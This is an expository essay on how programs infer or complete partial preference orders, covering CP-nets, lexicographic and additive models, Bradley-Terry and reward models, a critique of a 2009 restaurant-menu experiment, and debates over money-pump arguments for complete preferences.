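- The user prefers a medium-quality hotel in the centre to a luxury hotel outside it, when both have pools.

Quality can't be the most important variable, because the user picks luxury in one comparison and medium quality in the other. The pool can't be the most important either, because the user passed up a pool. That leaves location, so a medium-quality hotel in the centre without a pool should beat a luxury hotel with a pool outside the centre.

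But suppose the user actually gives 2 points for luxury, 3 for the centre and 4 for a pool. These points fit all three pieces of information, yet the hotel in the centre gets 3 points and the other gets 6. Wilson calls this kind of inference adventurous and recommends it for systems that need some reason to show one option before another. It is less suitable for a decision that the user won't check.

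Lexicographic models also fail to capture conditional preferences. Wilson shows that the condition in a statement makes no difference, because the model has only one ranking of wines. A program would treat "with fish, white wine over red" as "white wine over red" and apply it to meat as well. Wilson's earlier paper avoids this by arranging the variables in a tree, where both the next variable and the ranking of its values can depend on earlier values. For example, a diner who chose fish might consider the wine next, while one who chose meat might consider the dessert. Wilson finds such orders psychologically plausible because people often focus on a few variables first, but offers no experiment to support this.

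### Checking every priority list quickly

Considering every list sounds slow, since ten variables have more than 3.6 million orders. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, show that a program can avoid going through them. To find out whether x must be better than y, it adds the opposite claim, that y is at least as good as x, and looks for a list that fits everything:

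1. Start with an empty list.
2. Add any variable, with a ranking of its values, that doesn't contradict a statement in view of the variables already on the list.
3. Repeat until no variable can be added.
4. Check whether the list satisfies every statement. If it doesn't, no list does, so x must be better than y.

To test whether t2 must beat t5, the program adds the statement "t5 is at least as good as t2". The dish can't come first, because fish would put t2 above t5. Nor can the wine, because white wine would put t5 above t3, or the dessert, because cake would put t5 above t0. The program can't reverse these preferences between values, because the diner has stated them. The list stays empty and fails to satisfy the statements, so t2 must beat t5.

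Step 2 never has to undo a choice. Wilson and George prove this for a large class of statements, including choices between outcomes and statements under either the ceteris paribus or the strong reading. With n variables, s statements and at most d values per variable, the method needs no more than about s × n² × d! checks. For ten yes-or-no variables and 20 statements, that is about 4,000 checks. By contrast, the corresponding question for CP-nets is PSPACE-complete in general.

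The speed depends on a strict order of importance. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, allow several criteria to be equally important, in which case a program combines their costs before comparing. In their example, costs are added and lower is better:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
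| α | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| β | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| γ | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the user prefers α to β. Only criterion 1 favours α, so under a strict order of importance criterion 1 must come first, and α also beats γ. But if criteria 1 and 3 are equally important, α and γ both have a total penalty of 1, and criterion 2 doesn't break the tie. The program can then no longer infer that α beats γ, though it can still infer that γ beats β.

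If even two criteria may share a level, the general problem becomes coNP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to show that none exists. The problem becomes easy again if the groups of criteria that share a level are fixed in advance, because each group then works like a single criterion.

### Adding up points

Priorities never allow several small advantages to outweigh a big one. An additive utility function does, by giving each value some points and adding them up:

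u(menu) = f₁(dish) + f₂(wine) + f₃(dessert)

The program again considers every function that fits. Each choice gives a linear inequality, so a standard linear-programming solver can find out what follows. Suppose the diner has only chosen t0 over t5. Both menus have white wine, so its points cancel, and

u(t0) − u(t5) = u(t2) − u(t7).

The diner must therefore also prefer t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream) to t7 (meat, red wine, cake). The ceteris paribus statements and the choice alone would not determine this preference, because the diner might feel differently about fish and cake when the wine is red.

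The next table shows how much each assumption adds once the diner has chosen both t0 and t3 over t5:

| Assumption | Strict rankings before the choices | Strict rankings after | Pairs still open after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else equal | 48 | 16 | 5 |
| Points add up | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Strict priorities | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Points can reproduce any order of priorities. With 4 points for fish, 2 for white wine and 1 for cake, the dish always decides first. Everything that follows from additive points therefore also follows from strict priorities, but the converse is false. In the pair t2 and t5, for example, fish alone beats white wine and cake together if the points are 7, 3 and 3, but not if they are 4, 3 and 3.

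Adding points feature by feature is wrong for people who care about combinations. A generalized additive utility function gives points to small groups of features instead, as in Braziunas and Boutilier's car-rental study. Suppose cake is worth 3 points, ice cream is worth none, and dish and wine get their points together:

| | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 9 | 4 |
| Meat | 3 | 2 |

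These points agree with all three of the diner's statements and with both choices. But t2 now gets 4 points and t7 gets 5, so the earlier conclusion about this pair no longer holds. Larger groups of features describe people's preferences more accurately but leave more comparisons open. At the extreme, a single group containing every feature can represent any full order.

### Weights that show hidden priorities

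Weighted logics attach numbers to goals instead of values. Consider a diner who wants fish, cake, and a wine that suits the dish (white with fish, red with meat). A program could give these goals the following weights:

- Fish: 3
- Suitable wine: 2
- Cake: 1

Each menu's penalty is the sum of the weights of the goals it does not meet. Menu t0 (fish, white wine, ice cream) lacks only the cake and has a penalty of 1. Menu t3 (fish, red wine, cake) lacks the suitable wine and has a penalty of 2. The program therefore ranks t0 higher, although the diner's CP-net does not rank either menu above the other.

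The weights also show the priority that a CP-net gives to a parent variable. If the suitable wine had a weight of 3 and fish a weight of 2, t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream) would have a penalty of 3 and t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream) a penalty of 4. That contradicts "fish over meat, everything else being equal", so fish must have the larger weight. Because the weights are written down, the diner can see this priority and object to it.

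The result also depends on how the program combines the weights. With the original weights, t2 and t7 both have a penalty of 3. Some weighted logics count only the heaviest missed goal, which gives t2 a penalty of 2 and puts it above t7. But this rule also makes t2 tie with t3, even though they differ only in dessert and the diner prefers cake.

### Turning choices into one score per option

The Bradley-Terry model estimates scores from choices without looking at features. It gives each option i a positive number wᵢ, called its worth, and assumes that

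P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

Suppose a restaurant records choices between t0 and t3 and between t3 and t5, but never offers t0 against t5:

| Pair | Result | Ratio of worths |
|---|---|---|
| t0 and t3 | 20 to 10 | 2 |
| t3 and t5 | 20 to 10 | 2 |
| t0 and t5 | Never offered | 2 × 2 = 4 |

If t5's worth is set to 1, t3 has a worth of 2 and t0 has a worth of 4. The model then predicts that t0 would beat t5 in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of choices. This prediction orders t0 and t5, which nobody has compared and which the ceteris paribus statements leave unordered.

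The prediction depends on one number per option being enough. If the restaurant later offered t0 against t5 and t5 won 20 to 10, the choices would form a cycle. Each menu would then have 30 wins and 30 losses, so the model would give all three the same worth and predict 50% for every pair, even though every pair had split 20 to 10.

Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from human comparisons. They usually write it with rᵢ = ln wᵢ:

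P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score r than the rejected one. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model can also score answers that nobody has compared, because it has learned which properties of an answer tend to go with being chosen.

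Giving each option a single score makes every pair comparable, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Equal scores don't necessarily mean that people are indifferent. The model also predicts a 50% chance of choosing either option if people can't compare the two and pick at random, or if half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The last case matters for language models because developers often pool comparisons from many people.

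Small differences in score are also easy to overinterpret. Pearce and Erosheva (2025), in *Bayesian Rank-Clustering*, point out that the standard analysis gives every option its own rank, even when options are equally good or the data are too few to separate them. Their version of the model includes a prior probability that two worths are exactly equal, so it can group tied options without knowing the number or size of the groups beforehand. They applied it to sushi rankings, the 2021 Minneapolis mayoral election and basketball results, among other data. The model makes uncertain rankings less misleading, but it still cannot represent incomparable options.

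### Every partial order has a full extension

All these methods assume something about how people form preferences. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that, even without such assumptions, every partial order can be extended to a full order that keeps all its comparisons.

For a finite set, the proof also gives a method for building a full order. We take any incomparable pair, x and y, put x above y, and add whatever follows by transitivity. This cannot create a contradiction, because y would already have to rank above x, and the two were incomparable. We repeat this until no incomparable pair is left. Since we could equally well have put y above x, the theorem guarantees a full order but gives no reason to choose a particular one.

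A few preference statements can have very many strict extensions. The diner's three ceteris paribus statements have 48, and adding a preference about a fourth yes-or-no feature, such as a starter, raises the number to 1,680,384. Even counting the extensions of an arbitrary partial order is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

### The full order that changes choices least

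Nishimura and Ok (2024), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, propose a way to choose among the extensions. For every possible set of options, they compare the choices a person could make under the partial order with those possible under a full order. A person could choose any option that nothing else in the set beats. The distance between the two orders is the number of options that could be chosen under only one of them, added up over all the sets. The best complete approximation is the full order with the smallest distance from the partial order.

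This measure gives more weight to the top of the order. If someone ranks five options from first to last, swapping the top two changes the choice in all eight sets that contain both. Swapping the bottom two changes the choice only in the set made up of just those two, because any larger set containing both also has an option that beats them.

One of their examples has four options, three in a chain and one that the person hasn't compared with anything. In menu terms, t1 beats t3, t3 beats t7, and t4 is uncompared. There are exactly seven ways to complete this order, four of them without ties:

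| Position of t4 | Distance from the partial order |
|---|---|
| Level with t1 | 3 |
| Level with t3 | 5 |
| Level with t7 | 6 |
| Any of the four positions without a tie | 7 |

Under the partial order, t4 is a possible choice in every set that contains it, along with the best available menu from the chain. If t4 ties with t1, it becomes the only possible choice in three sets: t4 with t3, t4 with t7, and t4 with both. The other sets don't change. Placing t4 in the chain without a tie removes one possible choice from each of the seven sets that contain t4 and at least one other menu.

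Nishimura and Ok prove that the best approximation always keeps every comparison in the partial order. They also give a shortcut for finding it. In each completion, an option scores 2 to the power of the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The best approximation is the completion with the largest total score. In the example, tying t4 with t1 gives 2⁴ + 2⁴ + 2² + 2¹ = 38, while a strict ranking gives 2⁴ + 2³ + 2² + 2¹ = 30.

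For the diner with three favourites, the best approximation ranks menus by how many favourites they include, which gives the same order as the ceteris paribus reading with either default. This follows from Nishimura and Ok's result about sets, since one menu beats another exactly when its set of favourites contains the other's. Nishimura and Ok say their result is not an argument for counting in practice, especially if some elements are known to matter more.

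Other distances give different results. The usual one, which goes back to Kemeny and Snell, counts the pairs of options on which two orders disagree. Nishimura and Ok show that under this distance, every completion that breaks all the open ties is a nearest order, so the diner's 48 strict rankings would all be equally good. Their own distance is more selective, but it treats ties and incomparable pairs alike, because both leave two options as possible choices. The distance between a person who can't compare any options and one who is indifferent between all of them is therefore zero.

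The result can also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the diner prefers t1 to several other menus, hasn't compared those menus with each other, and hasn't compared t0 with anything. If t1 beats two menus, two orders are nearest, one tying t0 with t1 at the top and the other tying it with the two menus at the bottom. If t1 beats three or more, the only nearest order puts t0 at the bottom with them. Adding another menu that t1 beats can therefore push t0 down, although the diner has said nothing new about t0.

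### Other people's answers

Collaborative methods assume that people who have agreed so far will also agree about the rest. The simplest version finds people with similar answers and lets them vote on the missing comparison, with more weight for those who are more similar. Suppose the diner hasn't compared t0 with t3, but has made ten other comparisons that three earlier guests also made:

| Guest | Agreements out of ten | Weight (share of agreements minus share of disagreements) | Preferred menu |
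|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.8 | t0 |
| B | 7 | 0.4 | t3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | t3 |

The program ranks t0 above t3, by 0.8 to 0.4, even though two of the three guests prefer t3. Other versions learn a short list of numbers for each person and each option, and predict a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This is like an additive utility function, except that the program learns the features itself.

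The best-known test was the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. About 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Contestants predicted ratings that Netflix had withheld, and Netflix scored them by root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of about 1.05 stars, and Netflix's own system reached 0.95. The winning team combined hundreds of models and reached 0.857.

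Other people's ratings were useful, but adding information about individual customers reduced the error by only about a fifth compared with using each film's average. An error of 0.857 stars is also large for ranking two films that a customer likes about equally. The contest tested only ratings that customers had chosen to give. Films that someone never chose to watch may differ from those they rated, so the error for the missing ratings could well be larger.

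## An experiment comparing completed orders with people's own rankings

One way to judge a completion principle is to compare the orders it produces with people's own rankings. Da Silva Neves and Kaci did this in 2009 with their eight menus and 30 students. They concluded that the optimistic and pessimistic readings fit people best, but the data support this much less than the paper suggests. They called their study the first empirical comparison of these readings, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

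### What the participants did

The participants were first-year psychology students at the University of Toulouse-Le Mirail. All were native French speakers, and none had taken a course on logic or preferences. They imagined composing a meal in a restaurant and ranked the eight menus in a booklet. They then compared 31 pairs: all 28 pairs of menus, plus fish with meat, white wine with red, and ice cream with cake. For each pair, they could prefer either option, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable.

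The researchers used these answers in three steps:

1. They listed 18 possible general statements, made up of nine comparisons in both directions. Three comparisons were unconditional, such as fish against meat. The other six concerned the dish with a given wine, the dessert with a given wine, or the dessert with a given dish.
2. For each participant, they kept the statements that were consistent with the menus the person preferred. This left between three and seven statements per person.
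3. They completed each person's statements under four readings and compared the results with the person's own ranking.

They left out menus that a participant hadn't ranked, and discarded every answer of "equally good" or "incomparable".

### The results

The researchers used three measures. The first was how often a person's statements contradicted one another under a given reading, so that no order could satisfy them all. The second was how far the completed order placed the person's favourite menu from the top. The third was the average distance between the two rankings over all the menus the person had ranked. Lower is better on all three. Standard deviations are in brackets:

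| Measure | Ceteris paribus | Strong | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 36.6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean distance to the favourite menu | 1.5 (0.81) | 0.83 (0.93) | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.65) |
| Participants in that mean | 26 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Mean distance over all ranked menus | 2.44 (0.63) | 2.46 (0.65) | 2.54 (0.71) | 2.53 (0.66) |
| Participants in that mean | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

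They tested the differences between neighbouring readings with t-tests, and counted a difference as significant if p was 0.05 or less:

| Measure | Readings compared | Result | Closer to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite menu | Optimistic, pessimistic | t = −1.43, df = 29, p = 0.16 | No significant difference |
| Favourite menu | Pessimistic, strong | t = 2.7, df = 28, p = 0.01 | Pessimistic |
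| Favourite menu | Strong, ceteris paribus | t = −5.7, df = 24, p < 0.001 | Strong |
| All ranked menus | Strong, pessimistic | t = −2.37, df = 18, p = 0.036 | Strong |
| All ranked menus | Ceteris paribus, strong | Not significant | No significant difference |
| All ranked menus | Pessimistic, optimistic | Not significant | No significant difference |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci write that the last measure broadly confirms the other two, but it separates the same two pairs of readings in the opposite order. On this measure, the strong reading came significantly closer to people's rankings than the pessimistic one, and ceteris paribus had the lowest mean of all.

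### Why the weaker readings were bound to do well

The stricter readings could hardly have scored better than the weaker ones on the first measure. Since the strong reading implies the others, any statements that are contradictory under the optimistic or pessimistic reading are also contradictory under the strong one. A reading that required nothing would score 0%, the best possible result.

The distance to the favourite menu has a similar bias. When a program builds an order from the top, the optimistic reading places each menu at least as high as the stricter readings do. If the researchers also built the strong and ceteris paribus orders from the top, and measured distance in levels, the optimistic order could not have placed anyone's favourite lower than the other two did, whatever that person liked. Their published algorithm for strong statements does build from the top.

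Ties at the top also lower the distance. For the diner who prefers fish, white wine and cake, the pessimistic order puts seven of the eight menus on the top level, so almost any favourite would get a distance of 0. A program with no information about preferences could tie all eight menus and get 0 for every participant, which is better than the optimistic reading's 0.55.

### Two percentages that don't fit together

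For the same reason, statements that contradict one another under ceteris paribus must also do so under the strong reading. But the paper reports contradictions for 36.6% of participants (11 people) under ceteris paribus and only 10% (three people) under the strong reading, which is impossible under its own definitions.

The two columns may have been swapped, although the paper's text gives the same figures as its table. If they were, ceteris paribus would be a fairly close third on the favourite-menu measure, and the strong reading would be last. The paper's most striking finding, that the reading behind CP-nets fits people worst, would no longer hold. The researchers' program may also not have followed the published definition.

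The participant counts also seem inconsistent. If 11 people had no ceteris paribus order, the mean for that reading should cover 19 people, as it does in the last measure, but the favourite-menu mean covers 26. This may be because the algorithm can place a few menus before it reaches a contradiction, which would sometimes be enough to identify the favourite.

### A distance that is hard to interpret

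On the third measure, which seems more informative because it uses the whole ranking, the four means are all around 2.5 and differ by at most 0.1. Two random strict rankings of eight menus differ by 2.625 places per menu on average, so perhaps none of the completed orders resembled people's rankings much.

That may be too harsh, because the measure can also penalize an order for having few levels. In the main worked example, the optimistic order puts t1 on top, then t2, t3, t5, t6 and t7 together, then t0 and t4 together. If a participant ranks the menus t1, t3, t2, t5, t6, t7, t0, t4, the two orders never rank two menus in opposite ways. But the mean distance is 2.375 if distance is the difference between a menu's place in the ranking and its level in the completed order. The mean is 1.375 if a menu's place in both orders is instead the number of menus above it.

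The paper refers to both levels and the number of preferred menus, so it isn't clear which the researchers calculated. If they counted levels, a mean of 2.5 could come from a very good fit or a very poor one. Counting levels would also favour the ceteris paribus and strong readings, which tend to produce more levels. The favourite-menu measure favours orders with many ties, while this one may put them at a disadvantage, which could explain why the two give opposite results.

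The last measure covers only the 19 people for whom all four readings gave an order. It leaves out everyone whose statements were contradictory, which may make the stricter readings look better than they are.

### Statements that nobody made

The researchers inferred statements such as "with white wine, I prefer fish to meat" only from participants' choices, which required them to already have a reading of what such statements mean. Suppose someone ranks each fish menu above the meat menu with the same wine and dessert, but ranks t7 (meat, red wine, cake) above t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream). "Fish over meat" is consistent with these choices under the ceteris paribus reading but not under the strong reading. The paper requires only that a statement be consistent with the person's preferred menus and doesn't specify the reading.

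The contradictions suggest that the test was loose. None of the 18 statements makes the preference about wine depend on anything, and none makes the preference about the dish depend on dessert, so the dependences can't form a cycle. Under ceteris paribus, the statements can contradict each other only if two of them rank the same two menus in opposite orders. For example, "with white wine, ice cream over cake" puts t4 above t5, while "with meat, cake over ice cream" puts t5 above t4.

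Every participant had compared t4 and t5 directly, so at most one of these two statements could match the person's answer. If the reported 36.6% is correct, the researchers attributed at least one such pair of statements to 11 people. One statement in each pair contradicted the person's answer, unless the researchers had discarded that answer as a tie or an incomparable pair. The contradictions therefore result at least as much from how the researchers chose the statements as from how people think.

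The list also contains no statement about which wine a person prefers with fish or with meat, although the paper's introduction uses one as an example. According to a 2016 tutorial on CP-nets by Thomas Allen, Judy Goldsmith and Francesca Rossi, three yes-or-no variables allow 488 different CP-nets. The list rules out all those where the wine depends on the dish, which is probably the most common dependence in a restaurant.

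Completed orders contain many ties. Discarding the ties and incomparable pairs that participants reported also removed a way to check whether participants considered those menus equal. Both kinds of answer are informative, as Gerasimou found when separating indifference from indecision in people's choices of gift cards.

### What the menu data could still show

Despite these problems, the experiment shows that several general statements can contradict one another when a program interprets them strictly, even if each roughly fits a person's choices. This happened for about a third of the participants under one of the two strict interpretations, though it is unclear which. A program that infers statements from choices should therefore choose an interpretation first and keep only the statements that hold under it.

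The booklets also contain better evidence than the paper reports. Each participant said directly whether they preferred fish or meat, white wine or red, and ice cream or cake. These answers are close to real preference statements, and comparing them with the participant's ranking requires no completion principle. If someone prefers fish to meat, for example, researchers could check which readings of that preference their ranking satisfies.

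Such an analysis would have to account for how easy each reading is to satisfy. Random rankings satisfy "fish over meat" far more often under the optimistic reading than under ceteris paribus. Suppose that of 30 people who prefer fish, 18 have rankings that satisfy the optimistic reading and 12 have rankings that satisfy ceteris paribus. If the rankings were random, we would expect 15 to satisfy the optimistic reading and only about two to satisfy ceteris paribus. The ceteris paribus result would therefore be much stronger evidence that the reading captures something about people's preferences, even though its count is lower.

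The researchers limit their result to familiar domains and don't claim that everyone's preferences work this way in every situation. But they describe their population as representative of Western people in general, which a sample of 30 psychology students at one university can't establish.

### Asking people to draw their own network

*CP-nets* describes its representation as "arguably quite natural in many circumstances". In *Αναπαράσταση πραγματικών προτιμήσεων χρηστών σε δίκτυα προτιμήσεων υπό συνθήκη*, a Greek master's dissertation on representing users' real preferences in CP-nets, Zitis (2018) tested whether people's networks match their choices. Twelve volunteers from Zitis's workplace, nearly all aged 18 to 25, made CP-nets for cars, drawing the arrows and filling in the tables themselves. Each network had eight features with two values each, such as black or red, classic or modern,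 and open or hard roof.

They then chose between photographs of 20 cars, with the features listed above each picture. They saw all 190 pairs twice, with the two cars on opposite sides the second time. In 313 of the 2,280 cases (14%), the volunteer picked a different car the second time, and Zitis left those cases out. The remaining 1,967 compare with the networks as follows:

| What the person's own network implied | Choices | Share |
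|---|---|---|
| The car the person chose | 441 | 22% |
| The other car | 289 | 15% |
| Neither | 1,237 | 63% |

When a network ranked one car above the other, its higher-ranked car was the person's choice 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Across the twelve volunteers, the figure ranged from 48% to 84%, and it was above 50% for ten of them.

Careless clicks can't explain most of the mismatches. If people slip at random, a 14% rate of changed answers implies that they err in about 7% of single choices. They would then have made the same error twice in fewer than 1% of the choices that stayed the same.

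Some mismatches probably come from the photographs. Two cars that differ in colour and roof also differ in make, shape and background, so the comparison never holds everything else equal. Others may come from the drawing task. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017), in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, note that computer scientists often assume people can write down their CP-net once someone explains the idea. Psychologists doubt that people have this kind of insight into their own preferences. The experiment can't distinguish a wrongly drawn network from a correct one that a program misinterprets.

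It is less surprising that the networks left 63% of the choices undecided, since a CP-net with eight yes-or-no features and no dependences leaves 81% of all pairs open. These 1,237 choices would be valuable for testing completion principles, because each records a stable preference about a pair that the network left open. Zitis didn't complete the networks, so it is unknown whether any of the usual defaults would have predicted these choices.

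### Learning a network from choices

A program can avoid the drawing problem by learning the network from choices. Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) presented the first empirical study of such an algorithm in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*. Zitis describes related experiments from Papageorgiou's dissertation. The learned networks predicted new preferences fairly well when the data came from artificial CP-nets, but did considerably worse with data from people. Papageorgiou suggested that this was because people chose inconsistently and some of the pictures looked too similar. The results improved when the algorithm used only choices that people had repeated.

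Inconsistency of this kind limits how well any completed order can match a person's ranking. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith cite a study in which consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi, then rated them a few minutes later. In 68% of cases, the order implied by the ratings didn't agree with the ranking. Two lists of ten can disagree because of a single pair, so the inconsistency may be less serious than 68% sounds. Even so, the result means that a completed order should be judged against how well people's own answers agree with each other, which the menu experiment didn't measure.

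In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argued that past choices alone can't validate a preference model, partly because researchers may introduce bias when they clean the data. They called for psychologists and AI researchers to design controlled experiments together, and described one in detail. The 2016 tutorial shows a similar task, in which participants drew "a map" of how they had just made their decisions, but gives no results.

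### Tests of default reasoning

Da Silva Neves and Kaci based their study partly on experimental work from 2002 and 2004 showing that people's inferences are consistent with System P, a set of basic rules for non-monotonic reasoning. This supports the highest-rank completion only indirectly, because people can follow System P without making the default assumption that System Z adds to it.

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren tested a related theory by asking people to evaluate formal arguments written in plain English. In most cases, people accepted the arguments that were acceptable under the theory. This is encouraging for formal models of reasoning, but the experiment tested which arguments people accept, not how they rank outcomes with no stated preference between them.

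Psychologists have also studied lexicographic rules, mainly to explain choices between gambles. People in those studies can see both options, so the studies don't test whether a list of priorities correctly fills in what someone has left unsaid. No experiment appears to have compared the highest-rank and lowest-rank completions while keeping the reading fixed.

### Separating meaning from completion

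A better experiment would test the reading and the default separately. To test the reading, researchers could tell participants that a diner called Anna prefers fish to meat, describe one of her choices, and ask whether she has contradicted herself. Asking about someone else keeps the participants' own tastes out of the answer. Four cases are enough to tell the main readings apart:

| What Anna does | Readings that she contradicts |
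|---|---|
| Chooses t7 (meat, red, cake) over t2 (fish, red, ice cream) | Strong |
| Chooses t6 (meat, red, ice cream) over t2 (fish, red, ice cream) | Strong, ceteris paribus |
| Ranks a meat menu first | Strong, ceteris paribus, optimistic |
| Ranks a fish menu last | Strong, ceteris paribus, pessimistic |

If people see a contradiction in the second case but not the first, they are using the ceteris paribus reading. The answers might well change with the wording, for instance if Anna says "I never eat meat if there's fish".

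To test the default, the researchers would spell out the meaning so that only the gaps remain. They could say that with fish, Anna prefers white wine to red whenever the dessert is the same, and that nothing else is known about her. Participants would then guess how she ranks two pairs of menus:

| Pair | Highest-rank completion | Lowest-rank completion |
|---|---|---|
| t0 (fish, white, ice cream) and t4 (meat, white, ice cream) | Equally good | t0 is better |
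| t2 (fish, red, ice cream) and t4 (meat, white, ice cream) | t4 is better | Equally good |

The possible answers should include "equally good" and "can't tell", because many participants may use neither default. If the task uses menus, participants may fill the gap with their knowledge that white wine rarely goes with meat. Repeating the task with invented products would show how much of the answer comes from the default and how much from knowledge of food.

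The last part of the experiment would test whether completion predicts what people want. Participants would state their preferences in their own words and, on another day, compare all the menus twice, with a real meal as a possible reward. The researchers would score each completed order only on the pairs that the statements left open, because all orders that satisfy the statements agree on the other pairs. They would compare these scores with those of two simple alternatives, random completion and the average ranking of the other participants. If a completion principle predicts no better than that average, a restaurant program would do better to recommend whatever most diners like.

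## Whether missing comparisons should be filled in at all

A completion principle could predict people's choices well and still give a diner preferences the diner doesn't have. The usual case for filling the gaps anyway is short:

1. The diner has to choose something.
2. A reasonable choice requires a ranking of the options.
3. So if part of the ranking is missing, someone has to supply it.

The first premise is true of most diners by the end of the evening, but not of the program that advises them, which can offer two menus or ask a question. Diners can often put off choosing too. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people who could defer a choice for a small cost chose more consistently.

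The second premise belongs to what *Nudges and hard choices* calls the Standard Model of autonomous choice. In this model, a person who compares two options always prefers one of them or finds them exactly equally good. But reasonable choice doesn't need that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out two rules for getting from preferences to choices:

- **Best:** choose an option that is at least as good as every other.
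- **Undominated:** choose an option that no other option beats.

The two rules select the same options when the preference order is full. If some comparisons are missing, the first rule may select nothing, while the second always selects something from a finite list, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. For instance, a diner who can't rank t0 (fish, white wine, ice cream) against t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream) can reasonably order either, since neither beats the other. A program shouldn't record this as a tie, because adding a version of t0 with free coffee would rule out plain t0 but not t6.

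Having to choose between two options doesn't require an agent to rank them. A diner who tosses a coin between t0 and t6 selects one without ranking them. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking rather than choosing. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, likewise rejects "the agent has to choose something" as an argument for completeness, because an arbitrary choice doesn't imply indifference.

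### Trades that leave the diner worse off

Another argument for a full order is that gaps could cost the diner something. Suppose the same diner has ordered t0 with free coffee, and can't rank it against t6 even with the coffee. The waiter makes two offers, which the diner knows about in advance:

1. Swap t0 with coffee for t6. The diner can't rank them and accepts.
2. Swap t6 for t0 without coffee. The diner can't rank these either and accepts.

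The diner now has the original meal without the coffee. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Ruth Chang suggested this one in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson (2022) discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends completeness as a requirement of rationality.

The diner doesn't have to accept both swaps, so Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing and grants that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. The waiter may end up having only exchanged one meal for another. Gustafsson is concerned with rationality, and argues that if a series of choices is irrational, then either at least one of the choices or the preferences behind them must be irrational. Neither swap seems irrational by itself, so the argument attributes the irrationality to the gap in the diner's preferences.

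Thornley replies that an agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The diner has given up t0 with coffee, so they keep t6 when the waiter offers plain t0. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness. It also never requires people to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they plan ahead. If they don't know which trades are coming, their ignorance may explain the loss just as well as the missing comparison does. Thornley writes about artificial agents because AI safety researchers had used money-pump arguments to predict that advanced AI systems would maximize expected utility, which requires complete preferences.

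The two positions differ over whether past choices can matter to a present one. At the second offer, the diner has no preference between the two meals, but given what the diner chose earlier, accepting would complete a loss that the diner could easily avoid.

The diner acts as if t6 were better than plain t0 only after swapping t0 with coffee for t6, so the rule does not amount to completing the order. A diner who started with t6 and never had the coffee could still take plain t0. A single full order would fit both cases only if plain t0 and t6 tied, but then t0 with coffee would beat t6 and the diner would have refused the first swap.

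Gustafsson also has a forcing version, which relies on a principle of precaution under which you should avoid any later decision that could make you worse off but not better off. That seems too cautious when you will make the later decision yourself and can make it well.

Even a successful money pump argument would give little support to completion principles. It would show that the diner should have some full order, but not which one, since ranking t0 first and ranking t6 first both stop the waiter. If a program picks the wrong order, the diner keeps the coffee but still gets the wrong dinner. Most diners also choose only once, so they never face a series of trades.

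### Acting where preferences run out

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, in *Choices without preferences* (2025), argue that rational people don't need complete preferences and that real people are unlikely to have them. They divide the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how a person ranks options and where the ranking has gaps, and implementation theory, which covers how the person should act when the ranking doesn't determine a choice. A completion principle merges the two by turning a rule for dealing with gaps into a claim about what the person prefers.

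The paper's supplement compares three policies for someone who is offered a swap between goods they can't rank:

| Policy | Response to the offer |
|---|---|
| Random | Accept or decline at random. |
| Status quo | Decline. |
| Precedent | Follow earlier choices and whatever they imply by transitivity. If they don't settle the matter, choose at random. |

In the simulations, each good was scored from 0 to 1 on two qualities. One good was better than another only if it was at least as good on both qualities and better on one. Each simulated trader held two goods and, in each of 50 rounds, could swap one of them for a new good. Sher and colleagues gave both traders in a pair the same offers but different policies, and ran each comparison a million times. They then checked which trader's goods were clearly better by the traders' shared preferences.

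Traders who kept the status quo often ended up clearly better off than those who chose at random, and clearly worse off only 0.24% of the time. Traders who followed precedents did slightly better, never losing to the status quo policy and beating it 0.34% of the time. But this advantage depended on perfect memory. When each precedent had a 1% chance of being forgotten in every round, the status quo policy sometimes came out ahead, and at 10% its lead grew much larger. Because people forget, refusing unclear swaps is a sensible policy for them. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) similarly concludes that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by keeping what they have until something unambiguously better comes along.

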